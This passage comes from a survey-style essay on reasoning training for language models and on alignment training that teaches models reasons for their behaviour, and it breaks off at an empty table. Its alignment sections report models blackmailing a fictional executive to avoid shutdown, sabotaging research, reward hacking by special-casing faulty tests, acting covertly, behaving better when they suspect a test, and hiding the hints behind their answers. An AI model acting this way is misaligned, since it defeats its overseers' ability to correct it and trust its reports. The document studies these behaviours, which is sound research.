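Training on chains that reach the right answer is close to reinforcement learning. The action is the chain together with the answer, and the reward is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) treats STaR as one of three algorithms for this reward. Another is GRPO, which most of the later studies use. In its simplest form, GRPO samples a group of chains for a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward. If two of eight chains are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two correct chains more likely, with weight 0.75, and the other six less likely, with weight 0.25.

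If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero. STaR had the same problem but used a hint to get around it, and there is no hint here. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the questions that most require new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

The best-known system of this type is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human-written reasoning examples, rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. The resulting model wrote many solutions,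 and DeepSeek used the best of them in a supervised stage of about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised to cover R1). This stage is similar to a round of STaR. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Reasoning that predicts ordinary text

Checkable answers are scarce outside mathematics and programming, but a model's predictions of the next word can be checked against any text. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) trained a model to write a short thought between the words of ordinary text, and favoured thoughts that made the following text more likely. Such thoughts may help real models by splitting a difficult prediction into easier ones, though the paper notes that a perfect language model would gain nothing from them because its probabilities would already be right.

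*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) makes the task explicit. The model reasons, names the next token, and earns a reward only if the token is exactly right. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this all-or-nothing reward with

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability of the next word from 0.1 to 0.4 earns log 4, or about 1.39, and a thought that lowers it earns a negative reward. The gradient changes only how likely the model is to write that thought.

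The gains over fairly careful baselines are large. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had finished ordinary pretraining, and averaged its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. One control model continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. All the models then went through the same supervised and reinforcement training.

| Model | Before further training | After identical further training |
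|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, unchanged | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 1.7B, ordinary training on the same text | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen 1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

RLP uses much more computation than the control on the same amount of text, because the model writes out thoughts. In a separate test, the researchers equalized computation by giving the control 35 times as much text. The control reached 38.0%, and RLP reached 43.4%. With computation matched, RLP also beat the all-or-nothing reward by 42.9% to 35.7%.

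RLP's lead shrank with later training, from 5.2 points to 2.6 over the small control model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with that training. Ordinary pretraining scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%, on one of the three averages behind the larger model's final score, the one for science questions with sampled answers. Later training would probably have taught the models much of what RLP taught them early on.

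Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta take a similar approach in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). An existing model inserts reasoning into pretraining text. The new model first learns to imitate the augmented text, and then a judge rewards it for useful thoughts. All of this happens before the usual training on questions and answers.

### Changed rules and changed images

So far the tests have mostly resembled the training questions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules or appearance changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested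 with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. To test changes in appearance, the researchers used red cards after training on black ones, and other cities after training in New York.

| What changed | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
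| Directions, streets as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, streets as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Both methods used the same model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and the same amount of computation. Supervised training made the model worse at every changed task, while reinforcement learning made it better at every one, though only by about three points when the card values changed.

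These results also depended on supervised training and feedback from a checker. Every run in the table began with some supervised training. Without it, the reinforcement learning runs on the card game failed because the model's answers were too rambling to grade. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had overtrained on demonstrations. The checker's feedback let the model revise its answers. Accuracy on the changed card values rose by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

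Later studies dispute the claim in the paper's title more than its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the poor generalization to the fixed wording of the training prompts. A model that always sees the same instruction can ignore it, a shortcut like those in SNLI. Varying the instructions restored generalization to new ones, and adding chains of thought helped on harder problems, such as larger puzzle grids. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples contained no long chains of thought, so their result is less relevant to training with reasoning than their title suggests.

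A second reply is that reinforcement learning uses more data. It samples many chains per question, so its model learns from far more chains than a typical supervised dataset contains. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this difference in Qwen models. Giving supervised training as many correct chains as reinforcement learning greatly improved its generalization, and matching the total number of sampled chains made the two methods generalize equally well. With a careful mixture of data sources, supervised training then generalized better than reinforcement learning.

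Chu and colleagues also have support. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found reinforcement learning consistently better for legal translation and lists similar results elsewhere, including an 8-point advantage on unfamiliar medical questions. But few such comparisons equalize the number and variety of reasoning chains, so Hou and colleagues' explanation could account for many of these results.

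### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model that learns only from chains of reasoning it already writes occasionally may learn nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that 1% to 50%, average accuracy rises sharply, but pass@256 changes little.

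At k = 1, the trained models always outperformed the base models. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the pattern was similar for programming and visual problems. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

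Yue and colleagues read the chains for 25 school maths problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, they found at least one chain with correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The trained models' chains also looked like ones that the base models were likely to write, but this check used only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's chains solved more problems than its base model at every k, presumably because those chains contained reasoning that the base model lacked.

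*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which training on a single question, or even with random rewards, gave Qwen models most of the usual gain. Such training can hardly teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

The replies focus on individual steps rather than whole solutions. A model may be capable of every step in a problem without ever writing a complete solution. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an invented formal grammar and controlled everything the model saw in pretraining, so the researchers knew what it could have learned. The model had to simplify expressions by applying known rules and write out each step. Reinforcement learning first made the individual steps more reliable, then combined them into procedures that did several steps at once. *How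 Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and found that what the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to longer problems and new combinations of operations.

By late 2026 the two sides had moved closer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accepts that reweighting existing solutions cannot explain all the gains, and that reinforcement learning can combine known skills in ways the model had not shown before. In its experiments, training mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, while poor planning still limited them on more novel problems, a limit it calls a "coverage wall". The two sides still disagree, largely about how often models learn such new combinations when they are big and nobody controls their pretraining data. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether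 a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model.

### Longer thinking or better parameters

A model trained to reason usually writes more before answering than one trained on answers alone. The gap between STaR's 72.5% and the answers-only model's 60.0% could therefore come from training on rationales, from writing out reasoning during the test, or from both. The training objective covers only answers given after reasoning. It raises the probability of the right answer averaged over chains of reasoning, which *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes from the probability when the model answers directly. Finding out whether training also improved direct answers requires testing the model with reasoning turned off.

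Hybrid models have a setting that controls whether they think before answering, so the same model can be tested with and without written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. It solved 74% of the problems with thinking on, writing over 16,000 tokens per problem, and 17% with thinking off, writing 2,700. The same parameters produced both results, so most of the performance on hard mathematics depends on the written steps. However, the 17% doesn't cleanly measure how much learning to reason improved the parameters, because Qwen3-8B was also trained to answer directly and there is no otherwise identical model that never learned to reason.

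Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with thinking switched off, and accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%. The answers also grew to 7,200 tokens, with ten times as many phrases like "wait" and "let me check", because the model had begun to reason inside its answers. To test whether this reasoning, rather than better parameters, caused the gain, they found a small set of directions in the model's activations that separates the thinking and non-thinking modes. Resetting the trained model's activations along these directions to their original values removed 75% of the improvement.

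Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods. Undoing the drift towards the thinking mode removed 42% to 79% of the gain, depending on the model and method. They also pushed the untrained models in the thinking direction, without changing any parameters, and reproduced 92% to 110% of the best gain from training. Pushing along a random direction had essentially no effect. Some of the gain remained after they undid the drift, so training may have really improved direct answering, but by less than the headline accuracy suggests.

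Reasoning is therefore hard to switch off completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that even frontier models with reasoning disabled sometimes include a compact reasoning step in a short answer. A fair test has to limit what the model writes in its answer as well as its official thinking.

Training a model to give short answers shows that it depends on written reasoning much more for some problems than for others. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) added examples without reasoning to Qwen3-8B's training data. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the model's answers shrank from about 8,000 tokens to 1,600, and its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 43.3%. On school maths problems, its accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.3%.

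For some tasks the written reasoning contributes almost nothing. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models judged which of two research ideas would work better. Supervised training on reasoning gave 37.5% accuracy, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 71%, still below a model trained to answer directly. The reasoning got shorter during reinforcement learning. One model stopped writing any, and when the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict. The gain can't have come from those sentences, so reinforcement learning must have improved how the parameters produce the verdict. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that reads several proposed solutions and then gives a final answer. Its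 reasoning got shorter during training, and a version trained without any was only slightly less accurate, probably because the proposed solutions already contained the necessary reasoning.

Recalling facts falls somewhere in between. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning improved answers to trivia questions much more than supervised training on correct reasoning chains did. The trained model wrote longer chains than the original, but on questions that only it answered correctly, it often stated the answer early instead of working towards it.

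## Alignment training that teaches reasons for behaviour

In alignment training, developers show a model examples of the behaviour they want or reward it for behaving that way, and rely on it to generalize to situations they never thought of. Programs can check a model's answers to maths problems, but not whether it behaves well in such situations. Since 2024, several AI companies have tried to improve this generalization by also teaching models the reasons for the behaviour.

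### Tests that tempt a model

Much of this work uses scenarios from *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of language models that can take actions such as sending emails. In the best-known scenario, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the shutdown. In two other tests that Anthropic's researchers use, a model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

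All of this is fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the study. But *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short summary of its later work on the problem, reports that models from many companies misbehaved in the tests and that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehaviour to earlier alignment training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

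### Correct conduct, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples of good behaviour. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the ones in the tests, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misconduct on the three tests from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given that every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

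They then had Claude write the responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the transcripts in which Claude behaved correctly. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%.

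In a sample transcript from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly analyses the rival's safety record, and rules out sabotage in a single sentence about integrity. In a sample from the second set, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data. It lists its ethical obligations, calls the change a falsification of records, and plans to object openly through the proper channels.

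"Reasoning" here means explanations in the visible response. For all of these datasets, Kutasov and colleagues turned off Claude's "extended thinking" mode, in which it writes a separate chain of thought before responding. In the second sample, the explanations come before the plan of action, so the plan can still depend on them.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In each conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

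In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to pick a threshold. It explains that operations teams, executives and possibly regulators should make that decision, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse.

To produce the data, Claude drew principles from its "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and invented situations that test them. It wrote the user's message and revised it to sound more natural. It then wrote a reply with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote the reply to fit the constitution more closely.

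| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, added instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, added instructions, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

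Training on three million tokens of advice was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also generalized better, with the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment of Claude's conduct. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the newer methods.

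### What else differed between the datasets

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments show that correct actions are not enough, but the datasets also differed in ways other than their reasons, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The results were similar when the researchers cut several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain them. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the text it was then trained on, so, unlike in most distillation, the reasons did not come from a more capable teacher.

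The quality of the responses is a harder problem. The added instructions asked for openness and deference to humans, so they probably changed what the model did as well as how it explained itself. The filter only guaranteed that the model avoided the one obvious wrong. The rewriting step could change anything in a reply, including the advice, tone and level of detail.

The ablation of the rewriting step is also puzzling if reasons alone explain the improvement. Before the rewrite, Claude had already written its advice with part of the constitution in the prompt, yet training on that advice left misconduct at 19%. In the test-like scenarios, added instructions alone had reduced misconduct to 3%. Perhaps the first drafts gave few reasons, but the researchers did not measure this. The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens has a related weakness, because it changes the topic and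 also adds a rewriting step, which the researchers describe only for the advice.

A cleaner test would keep the rewritten replies but delete their reasons, or attach each set of reasons to a different dilemma. *Teaching Claude Why* has no such control, though Shrestha and colleagues did something similar with image regions, and Wadhwa and colleagues did so with the words of rationales.

Another of its experiments improved conduct without adding reasons. The researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. With these additions, scores on the three tests improved faster. The effect was small, but it shows that variety in the training data can help by itself.

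It is also unclear how the training affects behaviour at test time. Models that resort to blackmail often write that shutdown would prevent them from reaching their goal. After training on advice, a model in the same scenario wrote out five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The training may have made the model refuse whether or not it writes out its reasoning, or it may have taught the model to write a deliberation that leads to refusal. The second possibility matters only if the written reasons cause the behaviour, which needs separate tests.

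A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and checked whether style could explain the gains. Advice-style training brought mild to significant improvements on four safety tests that differed from the training data. One test measures whether a model playing a therapist will endorse a client's delusions. Many of the training replies opened by validating the user's feelings or by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The team trained one model without the replies that had the first kind of opening and another without those that had the second. Both models used the openings less but did about as well on the delusion test as the model trained on all the data, so the openings were not the source of the gain.

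The style of training examples can still harm a model's behaviour. In an early attempt, the same team wrote examples in which Gemini asks for clarification when a question is vague. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### A bad habit learned from correct answers

If reasons in the training data can spread good conduct, they should also be able to spread bad conduct, and *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found evidence that they can. The experiment used programming problems that each came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for the wrong one.

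GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first worked on these problems with a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked them by hand for cheating that the automatic judge had missed. They then deleted the prompt that encouraged cheating and trained the model on these honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training.

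In the text before these solutions, about half of the responses mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The response discussed adding a special case to get around the test, but then gave the correct program. Training on such responses apparently taught the model to think about cheating, and it then cheated more often.

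Cheating fell when the researchers kept the original prompt during training. They also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In those two models, it still remained higher than when they were trained with the original prompt. The transfer to other models suggests that at least part of the effect comes from the visible content of the responses. Language models can also pick up a trait from text written by a copy of themselves, even when nothing in the text reveals the trait, but this seems to depend on the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it being the same.

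This experiment followed the same procedure as the one behind Anthropic's 3% result. Researchers added instructions while a model wrote its responses, filtered the responses by conduct, and removed the instructions before training. In both cases, the model also learned something that the filter ignored. The two experiments are good evidence that training on correct conduct can have opposite effects depending on the text around it. However, neither tested the conduct alone. For Azarbal and colleagues, that would have meant training a model on the honest programs without the reasoning, and they agreed with readers who suggested this test. They also saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

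The same method can also work in reverse. Azarbal and others later proposed generating responses with a prompt that discourages misconduct, then training the model on those responses with a prompt that tolerates it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly report that putting an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training lowered misconduct further.

### Reasoning from a written policy

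Anthropic's explanations were part of the visible response. OpenAI had earlier trained the hidden chain of thought that comes before the response, in a method called deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), older methods used written safety policies only to decide which responses were good, so the model had to infer the policies from examples instead of learning them directly.

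Deliberative alignment starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI puts the relevant policy in the prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then a response. A second model, given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn the policy's content and how to apply it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score new responses.

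In one example, a user asks in a simple letter code how to make a payment the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, notes that the code is probably a trick, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, resisted such tricks better than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about the policy, because o1 was also more capable and could think for longer. OpenAI later used the method for models that anyone can download, including GPT-OSS-20B, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

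### Models that recognize a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, compared the same models before and after using deliberative alignment to train them against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The models learned a short set of principles under which they must not act covertly, must refer unclear cases to humans, and must not let any rationalization override these rules.

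OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, after the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in the reasoning model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. This was a serious test of generalization because it used more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training environments. But the training also included many examples of honest conduct, so the drop doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

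The improvement was smaller on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. In these, a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Training lowered the deception rate from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

The gap may exist because the models recognized the artificial tests. After training, they more often wrote in their chains of thought that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers edited the chains, covert actions became more common if they removed thoughts about being tested and less common if they added them. Some of the drop to 0.4% may therefore reflect better detection of tests rather than greater honesty. Ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities also made the models more likely to suspect a test, so the problem is not specific to deliberative alignment. In Anthropic's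 original study, a Claude model likewise misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested.

Passing a known test also reveals little about how a model will behave in other situations. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original evaluation. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies and found cases of models secretly changing code and helping to conceal fraud. Anthropic also acknowledges that its auditing methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

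### Documents about values

A developer can also teach a model reasons for its behaviour without training it to explain itself. In midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and training on conversations, the model learns to predict documents about how it should behave and why. This is more like reading about ethics than explaining one's own decisions, so midtraining's successes are not evidence that practice at explaining helps.

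Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories describe the characters' decisions and motives but don't target the blackmail scenario. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models first trained on these documents kept their advantage during later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

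*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows with a toy experiment how such documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. Two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, first read documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. Both copies then learned the same preferences.

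The first copy came to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The second became more likely to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples fitted both values equally well, so the documents determined which one the model learned, much as explanations determined which feature Lampinen's agents learned. The documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by cheese examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents also had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value. Including both in the same training data wasn't enough.

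Li and colleagues then tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, in scenarios like Anthropic's. A model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The models had first trained on documents that discussed why fear of termination distorts judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The documents also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models then trained on short conversations that demonstrated good conduct.

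| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the researchers' version of deliberative alignment, which omits the reinforcement learning stage and so probably understates what the full method can do. Chains of thought alone also brought Qwen3-32B's misconduct close to zero when there were enough conversations. The documents made the biggest difference when there were few. The documents also directly addressed self-preservation, the main temptation in these tests, so the models didn't have to generalize as far as they did from cheese to politics.

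These models had learned to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents, as one of the researchers explained in the discussion under *Model spec midtraining*. The cheese experiment used the intended order, with the documents first.

### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that the advice experiments lack, using three versions of a policy with the same five rules. The first version stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many detailed subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and the researchers trained on the same amount of text for every version.

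Both longer versions, one with subrules and one with explanations, lowered misconduct compared with the bare rules. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving more detail about what the rules require, with or without reasons. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might argue that its own deletion is an irreversible action that a rule forbids. In Qwen2.5-32B, this failure occurred in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

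### When documents have little effect

OpenAI got much weaker results from midtraining. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), it trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they rejected the alternative. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematical reasoning and programming, with no safety training.

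On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. This suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the conduct they described. When the copies acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On the blackmail test, however, the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the other two, which agrees with Anthropic's results.

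The lack of later alignment training may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when combined with examples of good conduct, which OpenAI deliberately left out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got a large drop in blackmail when they followed their documents with only general chat data. OpenAI's documents were also about AIs in general, while most of Anthropic's described the character the model itself should have.

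Later training can also erase the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 3,000 documents that link AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison is uneven because the document-trained model had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. The documents avoided moral arguments and portrayed compassion as part of competent decision-making, so the result may not apply to documents that give reasons.

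The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks on midtraining before it had any success, and its early attempts often damaged Gemini's other abilities. Midtraining eventually improved most of the safety results, though less reliably than training on conversations. The document that worked best explained how to weigh the desired traits against one another and when not to act on them. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

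## Tests of whether trained explanations are true

A model can learn to give good reasons for its behavior that aren't the reasons it acted on. Counterfactual tests can detect this without knowing how the model works internally.

### The hint test

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. An experimenter adds a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours C, and the model switches to C. When the line is removed, the model goes back to B, so the line caused the switch and a faithful explanation has to mention the professor. If the model justifies C only with chemistry, its explanation is false, even if the chemistry is plausible.

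Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases such as a suggested answer to prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with hints. When a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning for correct answers improved acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training made models exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the reasoning reports where the answer came from.

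Young later tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not see one. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

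Hints in real use are rarely so explicit. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on topics such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed a user preference, such as one for liberal or conservative views. The preference appeared in either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, which was placed in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Answers followed the preference about half the time in every version. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

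All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool, or when they had to infer it, than when it came in the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

### Blaming the hint every time

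These rates cover only answers that follow the hint, so a model that cited the hint every time would score 100%. But if the model would have chosen C anyway, the professor made no difference, and an explanation that cites the professor is false. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes both cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't. In one test, a user asks for a verdict on a moral dispute and adds an opinion. When asked why another model had reached its verdict, Claude Opus 4.8 cited the user's opinion every time. The opinion had made a difference in only half the cases, so Claude was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

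In a more general test, an observer, usually another language model, reads an explanation and predicts what the model that wrote it will do on a changed input. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it, and the improvement measures how useful the explanation is. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes predictions on changed inputs from forward simulation, where the observer predicts the answer to the original input. Changing the input guards against the kind of label leakage found in e-SNLI.

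Researchers have begun to train models on the results of such tests. This training could improve a model's explanations, its predictions of its own behaviour when asked directly, or its performance on the original task. One of these can improve without the others. For example, a model might learn to predict that removing a hint would change its answer without getting better at chemistry.

### Training a copy to describe the original

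*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) trains "explainer" models to predict the results of experiments on a fixed target model. It compares a copy of the target with a different model trained on the same data. If the copy does better, the paper treats this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself in a way other models can't.

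In one experiment, the target completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome, and the explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In another, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. The target was Qwen3-8B in both experiments. The table shows how often the explainer's whole prediction was right.

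| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
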